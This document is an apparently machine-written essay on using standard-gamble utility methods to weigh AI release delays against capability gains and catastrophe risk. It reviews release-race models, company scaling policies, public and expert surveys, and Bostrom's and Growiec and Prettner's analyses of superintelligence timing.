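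The interviewer can measure how much this matters with *conditional gambles*, one about a release that follows a rival's and one about a release that doesn't. Both must use the same best and worst outcomes, with no rival release in either, because otherwise the answers will be on different scales and can't be averaged. For our executive, the full gain after twelve weeks with no rival has a utility of 0.815. Suppose they give the same release a utility of 0.50 if a rival released in week 6. The alternative is to release today with 60% of the gain, which has a utility of 0.70, and the executive doesn't mind a rival coming second. If r is the chance that the rival releases first, waiting is at least as good when

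0.815(1 − r) + 0.50r ≥ 0.70, which is the same as r ≤ 0.365.

The executive should wait if the chance that the rival releases first is 20% and release today if it is 50%. If the executive's estimate rose from 20% to 50%, an observer might think they had become less patient, although only their belief about the rival had changed.

Public statements about the AI race also mix beliefs and preferences. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is a belief about a rival. Bessent added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters", which is a preference. Taken literally, it violates continuity, because it would justify any risk for the slightest reduction in the chance that China leads. Executives can also use rivals as an excuse. If an executive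 still refuses to wait in the gamble that rules out a rival release, competition was not the main reason.

So far r has been a fixed number, unaffected by what the company does. But a rival also chooses its release date, and may bring it forward if it expects the company to release soon. The two companies are then playing a *game*, in which each company's best choice depends on what the other does.

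Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models release timing as a game between two firms. Each firm's model improves with time, but more and more slowly, and later profits count for less. Whoever releases first gets 70% of the market. In Qi's main example, a firm with no rival would release at time 2.40 (in abstract units), when its model has reached 91% of the highest possible quality. With a rival, each firm has a reason to release just before the other, so the first release comes at 0.38, when quality is only 32% of the maximum. Society would do best with releases at 2.64, because better models in this example also do less harm.

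The paper is a preliminary draft that hasn't been peer reviewed, and it contradicts itself. Qi writes that both firms release at 0.38, but also proves that they can't both release at the same early date in equilibrium. The paper's formulas imply that a firm whose rival releases at 0.38 does better by waiting until 2.40. The more plausible result is that one firm releases early and the other late, and each earns 60% of what it would have earned if both had waited until 2.40.

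The firm that releases at 0.38 has a discount rate of 0.1, the same as the firm with no rival, so it is equally patient. An observer who ignored the competition would need a discount rate above 2 to explain such an early release, and would overstate the firm's impatience more than twentyfold.

When a rival reacts in this way, the interviewer should ask for a separate estimate of r under each plan. Suppose the executive puts the chance that the rival releases first at 50% if the company says nothing, but at 20% if both companies publicly agree to wait twelve weeks. With the utilities above, the executive should release today if there is no agreement and wait if there is one. Expected utility can be used to compare the two plans, but not to determine whether the rival will keep its word. In Qi's model, firms ignore promises to wait unless others can observe and punish a breach.

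### Thresholds in company policies

AI companies also bind themselves with written rules, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for limiting catastrophic risks. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level.

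Read literally, a rule that forbids releasing any model above a threshold without set safeguards means that no capability gain, however large, can justify breaking it. If the rule also forbids any chance of such a release, it conflicts with continuity, much as a protected value can. It would also prevent every release, because no test can prove that a model is below the threshold. A company that releases a model after a reassuring test has accepted some chance that the test was wrong. An interviewer can ask how large a chance the company would accept, and the answer will be more useful than the rule's wording.

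But a rule doesn't have to describe anyone's preferences. People who expect to judge badly under pressure can reasonably commit to a rule beforehand. Suppose tests put ten models above the threshold over several years, and two of them would in fact be safe to release. Suppose also that a needless delay is a loss of 1 unit and an unsafe release is a loss of 10. Following the rule delays all ten models and loses 2 units. A committee that judged every case correctly would lose nothing, but the rule is better if the committee would wrongly release more than one in fifty of the models above the threshold. Given the pressure that targets and deadlines put on executives, a company that satisfies all four axioms could well choose the rule.

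One argument against a threshold rule is that a model just below the threshold may be nearly as dangerous as one just above it, yet the company must treat them completely differently. Another is that if rivals release similar models anyway, a company that pauses loses its lead and may prevent little harm. The rule also protects a company from pressure only if the company can't easily change it under that pressure.

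Anthropic changed its rule in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause, replacing a "binary trigger" with more flexible responses, and that a board member had written against "tying [ourselves] to the mast". One executive explained that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, which remained in version 3.4 of 8 July.

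Qi calls the change "a direct empirical confirmation" that competition makes such commitments collapse. The executive's explanation fits that reading, but one event can't confirm a model. Dropping the rule also left Anthropic free to choose whether to delay, and that November it delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, though no pledge required it to.

OpenAI took a different approach when it updated its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. It said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

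The clause can be consistent with stable preferences. Suppose that releasing a model with weaker safeguards would raise the yearly chance of a hospital shutdown from 0% to 1% if no similar model were available. If a rival's unprotected model had already raised the chance to 3%, the company's release might raise it only to 3.2%, because most attackers would already have what they needed. A company that accepted an extra 0.2 percentage points of risk but not an extra 1 point would release only in the second case, even though its utilities were the same in both.

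If several companies reason this way in turn, each can say that its own step adds little risk, even though the steps together add a lot. If "more protective" means more protective than the rival, the other companies can lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer, which may be very weak.

Rules that bind every company avoid this problem. In Qi's model, a minimum quality standard for both firms moves the releases to the best date for society. Under the paper's formulas, a compulsory waiting period would delay a model's release without changing its quality, because the wait reduces the payoffs of the first and second firm by the same proportion and so gives the first firm no reason to finish earlier. Qi concludes instead that the wait would backfire because firms would finish their models earlier and release worse ones, but this doesn't follow from the formulas.

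An executive may refuse a gamble in an interview only because company policy forbids it, which hides their trade-off rate. The interviewer can ask the executive to imagine that the board has suspended the rule for this one release, and then ask what would have to happen for them to propose changing it permanently. An executive who would propose a change as soon as a rival released first is willing to cross the threshold for a large enough benefit, and the interviewer can use the conditional gambles to estimate how large.

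## What has been measured about AI trade-offs so far

No published survey gives a weight for release delay or capability gain. The survey closest in form, *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025), asked people in the US and UK how much accuracy they would give up for speed in decisions on welfare applications. Governments can use AI to make these decisions sooner, but the AI may wrongly refuse more people.

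### Weeks against accuracy

In the first of three studies, 506 Americans were asked whether they would themselves prefer a public servant, who took eight weeks on average, or an AI program that was one to six weeks faster but made 5% to 30% more false rejections. They rated their preference on a scale from 0 to 100 for each of 36 combinations of speed and accuracy. In these ratings, a gain of one week offset a 2.4-point loss of accuracy. In a similar study of 739 people in the UK, where the public servant took four weeks, a gain of one week offset a 5-point loss.

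The British respondents gave up about twice as much accuracy as the Americans for each week saved, but a week was a quarter of their usual wait and an eighth of the Americans'. For each 1% cut in the wait, both groups gave up about 0.2 points of accuracy. People may therefore have judged the time saved as a share of the whole wait, although the countries and the benefits also differed. If executives think the same way, a week will seem longer in a two-month project than in a two-year one.

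These scores also include a dislike of AI. When the program was as fast and accurate as the public servant, the British respondents still leaned slightly towards the public servant, with an average score of 45. The third study avoided this problem by asking 402 Americans to choose between two AI programs, 30 times each. It was a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between options that differ on several features at once. In the scenario, public servants took 40 working days and wrongly rejected 30% of applicants. The programs cut the wait by up to half, but could raise the share of applicants wrongly rejected to as much as 45%.

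| | Welfare claimants | Non-claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of halving the wait on a program's chance of being chosen | +11 points | +19 points |
| Effect of 50% more false rejections | −58 points | −64 points |
| Implied weight of speed | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Implied weight of accuracy | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Extra false rejections accepted for a 1% shorter wait | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The two weights in each column are each effect divided by the sum of both effects. This calculation assumes that utility is additive and that choice probabilities rise in proportion to it. The weights apply only to waits of 20 to 40 days and false-rejection rates of 30% to 45%.

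For an applicant, each program is a gamble between receiving the benefit and being wrongly refused, though it wasn't described to respondents that way. At the claimants' rate, a decision one working week sooner justifies 2.5% more false rejections, which lowers the chance of receiving the benefit from 70% to 69.25%. Receiving it a week sooner must then be worth 70/69.25, or about 1.01, times as much, so a week's wait reduces its value to claimants by about 1%. None of the other surveys comes this close to a standard gamble on delay, but the figure comes from the pooled choices of about 200 people and doesn't show any individual's indifference point.

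### Safety against innovation

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a much larger conjoint experiment, run in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal would strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation. Governments or technology firms would set its rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally.

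Respondents were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if its objective was safety rather than innovation. Each of the other two features changed that likelihood by about 3 points. The 12.5-point figure includes the roughly 43% of pairs in which both proposals had the same objective, so respondents must have chosen safety about 61% of the time when the objectives differed. The effect of a safety objective was 22 points in the UK, 21 in Germany and 17 in the US, but only 3 in India and 1 in China, where it could be due to chance.

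Converting the three effects into weights as before gives 0.68 for the objective and 0.16 for each of the others. We can't use these weights to work out how much innovation people would give up for a given amount of safety, because safety and innovation were the two levels of a single attribute and neither was quantified. Someone who would delay AI by a week to prevent a disaster would choose the same proposal as someone who would delay it by ten years.

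The 61% doesn't measure how strongly people feel either. It could mean that nearly everyone leans slightly towards safety and often answers carelessly, or that three-fifths firmly want safety and two-fifths firmly want innovation. Some answers were certainly careless, since respondents chose the first-listed proposal 56% of the time. The questions also did not fix the level of risk, so the answers depend on people's beliefs about risk as well as their preferences. People who considered AI riskier preferred safety more strongly, which would be expected even if everyone had the same values.

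### What experts were asked

Surveys of experts have mostly collected opinions rather than trade-offs. In September and October 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 98 statements (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). A *risk threshold* is a combination of probability and severity of harm above which developers must take further measures. Some statements were proposals to base such thresholds on cost-benefit analysis, expert opinion, other industries' thresholds or people's preferences.

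The experts broadly agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, but not on how to justify a particular threshold. An expert who wants a cost-benefit analysis hasn't said what should count as a cost or how much it should count, so we can't infer any weights from that answer. The experts also warned that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. This is a good reason not to let executives supply their own probabilities in an interview about preferences.

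*What are AI researchers worried about?*, by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), reports a survey conducted in June and July 2024 of 4,260 researchers who had recently written papers on AI or related subjects. The survey found that 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater. Only 3% named existential risk, meaning a catastrophe that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, as their single greatest worry about AI.

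The other 97% may also give existential risk a high weight. A researcher may consider extinction a million times as bad as a wave of misinformation, but worry more about misinformation because it is already happening. The question about benefits and risks has a similar flaw, because it concerns AI as a whole. Someone who expects large benefits overall may still want to hold back a particular model for six months.

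O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. This comes closer to a trade-off, but it doesn't show what balance the respondents consider acceptable, which a standard gamble would have to measure.

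In the same paper, O'Donovan and colleagues criticise a 2023 survey that asked 2,778 researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something similarly severe. They object that such questions treat researchers as forecasters and hide the researchers' uncertainty and disagreement. This objection applies less to a standard gamble, which doesn't require respondents to forecast anything. But the interviewer still decides which outcomes to offer, and a respondent whose main concern is, say, the concentration of power in a few companies cannot express it in a choice between delay and capability.

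### Risk accepted per year of delay

The most explicit numbers come from a May 2025 argument on the forum LessWrong about how much risk would justify faster AI development, in the comments under KatjaGrace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025). One commenter observed that some people would happily take a 50% chance of death for a 50% chance of a superintelligent AI that shares human values. Another, Logan Riggs, replied that this leaves out the real alternative, which is to get the same AI later and more safely.

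With that alternative, the choice is a standard gamble. The sure option is to develop powerful AI safely a year later, and the gamble is to develop it now with a probability r of existential catastrophe. If safe AI now has utility 1 and the catastrophe has utility 0, someone who is indifferent between the two options assigns a utility of 1 − r to safe AI a year later. The table shows the rates the commenters gave.

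| Commenter | Whose preferences | What a year's delay costs | Risk accepted | Indifference probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher | His own | Deaths, and the danger of outside shocks | 0.1% | Not a standard gamble |
| Greenblatt | His own | Deaths only | 0.002% | 99.998% |
| Greenblatt | "Common sense" | Mainly deaths from old age | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong | Society's | A year of AI's benefits | 0.01% | 99.99% |
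| Matthew Barnett, who favours faster development | "Common sense" | Mainly deaths from old age | Nearer 1% than 0.1% | About 99% |
| Riggs | His own, counting only people alive today | Deaths, at 1% of people a year | 1% | 99% |

Greenblatt's two personal figures, 0.002% and 0.1%, differ by a factor of 50 entirely because they answer different questions. The 0.1% assumes that the US government is already delaying AI for years to make it safe. Each further year then brings perhaps a 1% chance of a shock, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, after which people might develop AI much less carefully, so waiting is also risky. If a year's deaths justify a risk of 0.002%, the shocks must account for the other 0.098%, which means that 98% of the higher figure reflects his belief about shocks. At a 1% chance a year, a shock would have to raise the risk of catastrophe by about 10 percentage points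 on average, though Greenblatt did not give this number himself.

Habryka at first thought 0.1% was far too high, and said he would be extremely surprised if any government knowingly accepted it. He agreed that the figure made sense after Greenblatt explained the shocks. On the simpler question of trading a year's benefits against a risk of catastrophe, Greenblatt's rate is a fifth of Habryka's, which reverses their apparent disagreement. But Greenblatt was describing his own values, while Habryka was guessing at society's.

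The three guesses about what most people would accept range from 0.01% to about 1%. This disagreement is about facts, so a survey could reduce it. For now, each side has only indirect evidence. Barnett pointed out that societies spend far more on healthcare than on preventing human extinction. Greenblatt replied that societies spend even less on fighting ageing, so by the same reasoning they would care little about the deaths that faster AI might prevent.

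Riggs's 1% and Greenblatt's 0.002% differ mostly because of how much weight each gives to future generations. Riggs compared the people who die in a year with everyone alive, and another commenter objected that this ignores people not yet born. Greenblatt used a similar death rate, 0.7%. If 0.7% of humanity dying is only as bad as a 0.002% risk of catastrophe, the catastrophe must be about 350 times as bad as the death of everyone alive, which makes sense only for someone who cares greatly about future generations.

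None of these rates comes from an interview, and people's answers about such small probabilities are unreliable anyway. Dividing the rates by 52 would not give the rate for a week's release delay, because they reflect the value of a year of everything powerful AI might bring, whereas holding back one model leaves users with the previous one.

### Gaining a year or refusing to wait

Greenblatt raised a further problem that directly affects release decisions. Accepting an extra 0.1% risk to get AI a year sooner may feel very different from refusing to wait a year to remove a 0.1% risk. The two choices should match under the axioms, because both are between an earlier date with more risk and a later date with less.

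Loss aversion can make a government's trade-off between delay and risk depend on its current plan. Suppose a government considers a year's delay exactly as bad as a 0.01% risk of catastrophe, but counts any loss from the current plan twice. If the plan is to wait, the extra risk is the loss, and the government will accept at most a 0.005% risk to save a year. If the plan is to go ahead, the lost year is the loss, and the government will wait only if that removes more than a 0.02% risk, which is four times as high a threshold.

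Fear of blame could widen the gap, since people are more readily blamed for making a change than for leaving an existing danger in place. Greenblatt's example was nuclear weapons, which pose large risks that governments seem to tolerate even though they could reduce them by making some sacrifices. Habryka's remark about governments concerned speeding AI up, but an AI company with a finished model usually has to decide whether to hold it back. Answers about speeding up could therefore make its executives seem more cautious than they would be in practice.

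An interviewer should therefore ask both questions, with the same two dates and two risks, and show the executive any difference between the answers. The executive may have a good reason for it, such as customers who have planned around a release date.

### Why public averages can't stand in

Averages of the public's answers hide large differences between groups, so they are a poor substitute for the weights that executives haven't provided. The seven-country experiment found an average effect of 12.5 points, which doesn't match the effect in either the UK or China. Welfare claimants valued speed less than non-claimants did, although claimants are the ones who wait for the money. Dong and colleagues warn that a government relying on averages could configure its AI in a way that goes against the wishes of the people it affects most.

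The people who decide on releases probably also differ from the average respondent. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 people who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 who had none of these. The effect of safety on choices was 8.5 points smaller in the first group. Nationality may explain some of this gap, because high incomes were most common in the Indian and Chinese samples, where the preference for safety was weakest. Well-paid managers are also in a very different position from an executive who knows the test results and may lose their job over the decision.

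People can also misjudge the preferences of those in other positions. Dong and colleagues asked some claimants and non-claimants to answer as if they belonged to the other group. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to let AI decide, by 6.4 points out of 100 in the US and 4.2 in the UK. The UK non-claimants did so despite earning a small bonus for each accurate guess, and knowing a claimant personally made no detectable difference. UK claimants guessed non-claimants' answers correctly on average. A researcher guessing an executive's answers may be no more accurate than the non-claimants were.

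Lundgren and Tallberg argue that rules in line with public opinion are more likely to last, so one might argue that the public's preferences should guide release decisions, whatever executives want. That would be a reason to ask the public about weeks of delay and amounts of capability, which nobody has done in these surveys. We would still need to measure executives' own weights to tell how far the two groups disagree.

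### A study of decision-makers

A study of the people who set release dates would have few participants. Suppose eight companies each have ten people with a real say. If they took part at the same rate as the experts whom Schuett and colleagues invited, 44%, there would be 35 respondents. At the 7.6% response rate in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, there would be six. The researchers would need introductions from board members or former colleagues instead of mass emails. They should also measure each person's trade-offs accurately instead of estimating an average, because no one would base a decision on the average of six executives from competing companies.

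Few executives would take part without strict confidentiality. If one said they would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hospital shutdown to release six weeks earlier, that answer would make a damaging headline and perhaps be evidence for a lawsuit. With 35 respondents, a job title and a company are enough to identify someone. The researchers should publish combined results for all companies and keep individual answers private, even though open data is now common in survey research. Schuett and colleagues listed the experts who agreed to be named separately from the results, and executives might accept the same arrangement. The questions should describe an invented model so that interviewers don't learn one company's release plans while talking to its rivals.

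Every question also has to state the chance of harm, rivals' plans and weekly revenue, so that respondents don't rely on their own assumptions, as the existing surveys let them do. A few questions should repeat the same choice with a different chance of harm, to check that the executive is using the interviewer's figure. Practice questions would also help. Dong and colleagues gave everyone two extreme cases and let them revise their answers before the real questions began.

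One session is not enough. If an executive's indifference probability varies at random by about 10 percentage points from day to day, averaging the answers from four sessions reduces the error to about 5. The sessions needn't be identical:

1. In the first, the interviewer finds the two weights with standard gambles.
2. A few weeks later, the interviewer repeats those gambles and adds direct trade-off questions.
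3. In the third, the executive compares two gambles instead of a gamble and a sure outcome, and answers the same question once as speeding up and once as waiting.
4. The last takes place just before a real release decision, to see whether deadlines and targets shift the answers in a consistent direction.

Busy executives will be tempted to send a deputy. The researchers could test whether deputies are good substitutes by interviewing some executives and their deputies separately, with each deputy answering as they think the executive would. If the answers matched closely, later studies could accept deputies and recruit far more people. The researchers could also ask a few hundred members of the public the same questions.

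## Using the weights to choose a release date

Suppose a model is ready with 70% of the possible capability gain, and 12 more weeks of training would deliver the rest. The executive in the running example must decide whether to release it now or wait. The table shows the score for each plan using the weights from the standard gambles, before and after a typical correction for probability weighting and loss aversion.

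| Weights (kD, kC) | Release now with 70% | Wait 12 weeks for 100% | Better plan | Break-even gain today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected (0.25, 0.60) | 0.775 | 0.815 | Wait | 75% |
| Fully corrected (0.17, 0.35) | 0.75 | 0.70 | Release | 64% |

With the uncorrected weights, an immediate release scores 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.775. The late release scores 0.60 + 0.40 × 14/26 = 0.815, since the delay uses up 12 of the 26 weeks. The last column gives the immediate gain at which the two plans would be equally good.

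The trade-off rate gives the same result more simply. Waiting adds 30 points of gain in 12 weeks, or 2.5 points a week. Near the best outcome, the executive would give up about 2.1 points to avoid a week of delay according to the uncorrected weights, and 3.0 according to the corrected ones. So the correction changes the decision from waiting to releasing now, but only if the model's gain today is between 64% and 75%. If new tests put it at 60% or 80%, the decision wouldn't depend on which weights are right.

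The company can also look for a third plan. Training often improves a model quickly at first and then more slowly. If six weeks would bring the gain to 88% or more, releasing then would beat both original plans under both sets of weights.

If the outcomes of both plans were certain, the interviewer could skip the gambles and ask which immediate gain would be as good as the full gain in 12 weeks. Utilities become useful when a plan has several possible outcomes. Suppose the training run might slip, delaying the full gain from 12 weeks to 20. With the uncorrected weights, the 20-week outcome scores 0.692. The executive should still wait if the chance of a slip is 20%, but should release now if it is above about 33%.

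### What could change the choice

The executive's answers were ranges, so the company should check whether the choice changes within them. At the most impatient end, with weights of 0.30 and 0.55, waiting still scores slightly higher, at 0.792 to 0.790. Waiting is therefore the better choice throughout the range of the uncorrected answers.

The corrected answers are less clear-cut. The choice switches from waiting to releasing when the executive would give up more than 65% of the gain to avoid a 26-week delay. The parameters fitted to the Murcia students' answers imply shares from 64% to 72%, which fall on both sides of that threshold.

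The shape of uD, the utility of delay alone, can matter more than the correction. This table gives the break-even gain for the four shapes discussed earlier.

| Shape of uD | Uncorrected weights | Corrected weights |
|---|---|---|
| Convex (2% a week) | 72% | 59% |
| Straight line | 75% | 64% |
| Concave | 89% | 83% |
| Launch event in week 8 | 55% | 35% |

Executives with the concave curve should wait 12 weeks whichever weights are right, because they lose little from a delay of that length. But an executive who has a launch event in week 8 should release now, because a 12-week delay would miss the event.

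An analyst who corrects the weights must also correct the curve. If probability weighting has shifted the curve's halfway point from 13 weeks to 16.6, as in the earlier example, correcting only the weights raises the break-even gain from 64% to about 76%. The analyst would then recommend waiting when correcting both would lead them to recommend release.

So far both plans carry the same risk of harm. Suppose instead that the 12 weeks would also lower the chance of a hospital shutdown by one percentage point. With the corrected weights, releasing now scores about 0.05 higher than waiting, so waiting becomes better if a shutdown is more than about five times as bad as going from the best outcome to the worst. The company only needs to know whether a shutdown passes that threshold, not exactly how bad it is. The interviewer can ask whether the executive would rather have the worst outcome for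 certain, with no gain after 26 weeks, or the best outcome with an added 20% chance of a shutdown. An executive who prefers the worst outcome should wait. The certainty effect pushes people towards that answer, so a slight preference for it is weak evidence.

Changing one input at a time can miss combinations that matter. Commey varied 13 inputs together, in 2,048 combinations, to see which of four ways of releasing a model would be best for society. Keeping the model under the company's control was best in 7.7% of combinations when the inputs had narrow ranges, and in 32.3% when they had wide ones. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. A product team could make its favourite plan look safe by choosing the ranges that suit it, so the company should agree on the ranges before anyone sees the scores.

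### What a week of delay costs a laboratory

Most models of release timing assume a cost of delay instead of measuring it. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, study a laboratory that can give a new AI model to defenders, such as software companies, before anyone else gets it. Defenders benefit from a head start because it takes longer to test and install a fix than to exploit a flaw. The laboratory chooses a head start of W weeks to maximise

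defenders' welfare − c × W,

where c is its cost of withholding the model from everyone else for one week. One unit of welfare is the damage that attackers do in a week by exploiting a flaw that no user has fixed.

Landolt and colleagues write that c, the laboratory's cost per week of head start, can't be observed directly. They tried values from 0 to 0.5 and used 0.05 for their main results. With c at 0.05, the best head start for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic first gave to selected partners, is 24 weeks if there are two flaws to fix and 12 weeks if there is one. The 24-week head start raises defenders' welfare by 3.48 compared with releasing the model to everyone at the same time. The laboratory's cost is 24 × 0.05 = 1.2, so the net benefit is 2.28.

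As c rises, the best head start shrinks in steps, because another week is worthwhile only if it adds more than c to defenders' welfare. In the published figures, 24 weeks is best when c is 0.05, so no head start has a net benefit above 2.28 at that value. Raising c further reduces the net benefit of a W-week head start by W × (c − 0.05), so the head start can beat immediate release only if this reduction is less than 2.28.

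| Cost per week (c) | Best head start |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 24 weeks |
| 0.15 | at most 22 weeks |
| 0.25 | at most 11 weeks |
| 0.50 | at most 5 weeks |

The recommended head start therefore falls from nearly half a year to about a month or less within the range of costs the researchers tried. They also tested how much the result depends on their estimates of each AI model's capabilities, which came from five simulated experts, all played by another AI model. In the one-flaw version of the Mythos case, some head start was best in 95% of 150 random draws. The draws varied only the capabilities, so the test did not cover uncertainty about c.

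A standard gamble could measure c. The sure option is to give defenders the model now and everyone else in 24 weeks, with no damage. The gamble is to release it to everyone now, with probability p of no damage and probability 1 − p of six units of damage. If an executive is indifferent between the two when p is 80%, then 24 weeks of withholding are as bad as 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 units of expected damage, so c is 1.2 / 24 = 0.05. An executive who is indifferent when p is 50% has a c of 0.125.

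The usual errors apply here too, and the typical correction lowers the sure option's utility from 0.80 to about 0.51 and raises c from 0.05 to about 0.12. With c at 0.12, withholding the model for 24 weeks offsets about 2.9 of the 3.48 units that defenders gain.

Multiplying c by the number of weeks also assumes that the laboratory considers every week of delay equally bad, so it must be indifferent between a certain delay of 24 weeks and a coin toss between 0 and 48. If the penalty rose with the square of the delay, and was still 1.2 at 24 weeks, the last of those weeks would add about 0.1, twice c, and the best head start would probably be shorter.

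The formula also leaves out any interaction between delay and capability. Landolt and colleagues find that a bigger jump in capability justifies a longer head start, because it gives defenders a bigger advantage. But for our executive, a week's delay lowers the value of the outcome by 0.015 with the full gain and by only 0.010 with no gain. A bigger jump would also increase the loss from each week of withholding, so the head start might not grow at all.

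Another assumption is that attackers have only the previous model until the head start ends. In Commey's model, they can find a substitute before then. If attackers find an average of four substitutes a year, and defenders take an average of two years to put protections in place, a one-year head start has only an 11% chance of working. Commey assumes a constant penalty for delay. In the main example it is 0.10 a year, and a head start of 1.72 years narrowly beats an immediate open release with safeguards. At about 0.13 a year, the same head start would no longer be better.

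### When everyone's life is at stake

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the timing problem with the largest stakes: when to launch AI that far surpasses people, if the launch might kill everyone but might also end ageing. He considers only the interests of people alive today.

His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. A launch with a probability x of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if

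(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is the same as x < 97%.

This is a standard gamble in which the sure option is 40 more years. If utility is proportional to years of life, that option has a utility of 40/1,400, or about 0.03. Few people facing a real gamble would be indifferent between 40 more years and a 3% chance of 1,400 years with a 97% chance of immediate death. Bostrom himself observes that few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once.

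He therefore also considers a concave utility for years of life, using estimates from health economics. With his middle estimate, the limit falls only from 97% to 93%. Those estimates concern current lifespans, and nobody knows whether the same curve holds for 1,400 years. Discounting lowers the limit much more. If people discount future years at 3% a year, 1,400 years are worth less than twice as much as 40, and the limit drops to 44%.

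The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom also calculates the best delay. He assumes that safety work reduces the risk by a fixed fraction each year. A further year is worth waiting for, roughly, if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than people's chance of dying that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded. His formula, without discounting, gives these delays:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Delay if risk is 20% now | Delay if risk is 50% now | Delay if risk is 80% now |
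|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 8.8 years | 18.0 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The longest delays come when safety improves at a moderate rate, because waiting achieves little if safety improves very slowly, and a short wait is enough if it improves very quickly.

Discounting can make the release date later or earlier. For a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, a 3% discount rate lengthens the delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years, because the extra centuries count for less. But if life after the launch would be twice as good, the same rate shortens the delay from 9.2 to 6.7 years, because people are impatient for the better life. Adding the concave utility lengthens the delay again, to about 8.4 years.

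The obvious objection to Bostrom's model is that it leaves out the people who would never live if humanity went extinct. In the model, a 19% chance that everyone dies is just as bad as the certain death of 19% of people, although humanity could recover from the second. Bostrom says that he is examining one moral perspective among several, and that his results don't imply any particular policy. A defender could add that governments give little weight to people in the distant future.

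However, even a moderate concern for the future changes the answer. Suppose we add a term to Bostrom's formula for how much each living person values humanity's survival, apart from their own. In the case with a 9.4-year delay, if people value humanity's survival as much as 140 years of their own lives, the delay grows by only about a year. If they value it as much as 1,400 years, the delay grows to 17 years, and if they value it as much as 14,000 years, to 39 years, by which time the risk is below 1%.

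One can also object without appealing to future generations, because people alive today care about more than how long they themselves live. A grandmother who would benefit from an early launch may want a later one for her grandchildren's sake. Bostrom replies that the young also care about their parents and grandparents, so these concerns may roughly cancel out. That is plausible for concern about relatives, but no similar opposing concern offsets a wish for humanity to continue.

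Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence, which would make waiting safer. Bostrom accepts this, writing that it might make sense to launch in 50 years if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They ask how much extinction risk a planner acting for humankind's benefit would accept for faster economic growth from AI. With the level of risk aversion they consider realistic, the planner may reject the technology altogether unless the risk can be reduced to zero. The expected benefits can outweigh extinction only if utility can grow without limit as people get richer, and even then the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk.

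A ceiling on utility limits how much extinction risk a planner would accept. Suppose present living standards already provide 95% of the utility that unlimited wealth could. With unlimited wealth as the best outcome and extinction as the worst, the present has an indifference probability of 95%, so the planner would accept at most a 5% risk. At 99%, the limit would be 1%. In Bostrom's model, the main benefit is longer life, and his utility function never levels off. He cites earlier work by the economist Charles Jones, who found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces mortality. So the two papers disagree largely about what AI would deliver and how quickly further gains stop adding utility. Surveys could measure how quickly that happens, although answers about 1,400-year lives would be hard to trust.

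Growiec and Prettner also divide the probability of catastrophe into parts that an interviewer could ask about separately: the chance that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over important decisions, that its goals are wrong from the start, and that it can't correct them if they go wrong later. If each is 50%, the total probability of catastrophe is 19%. If they are 100%, 30%, 30% and 50%, the total is 20%, but the chance of a takeover that turns out well rises from 6% to about 10%. People who report similar totals may therefore have different odds of the other outcomes in mind. Growiec and Prettner know of no study that has asked experts for these four numbers.

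### A procedure for a company

No published study appears to have tested a complete procedure for using these methods in release decisions. The steps below combine findings from other settings with proposals.

1. *Interview before anyone sets a launch date.* There is evidence that targets can change managers' choices. That early interviews avoid the problem is a proposal.

2. *Interview members separately.* The experiments on group decisions and accountability support this step, but nobody has compared separate and joint interviews about release dates.

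3. *Use at least two methods.* The evidence is strongest here, because the methods so often disagree. One of them should be a direct trade-off question. Whether seeing the conflict leads executives to better decisions is untested.

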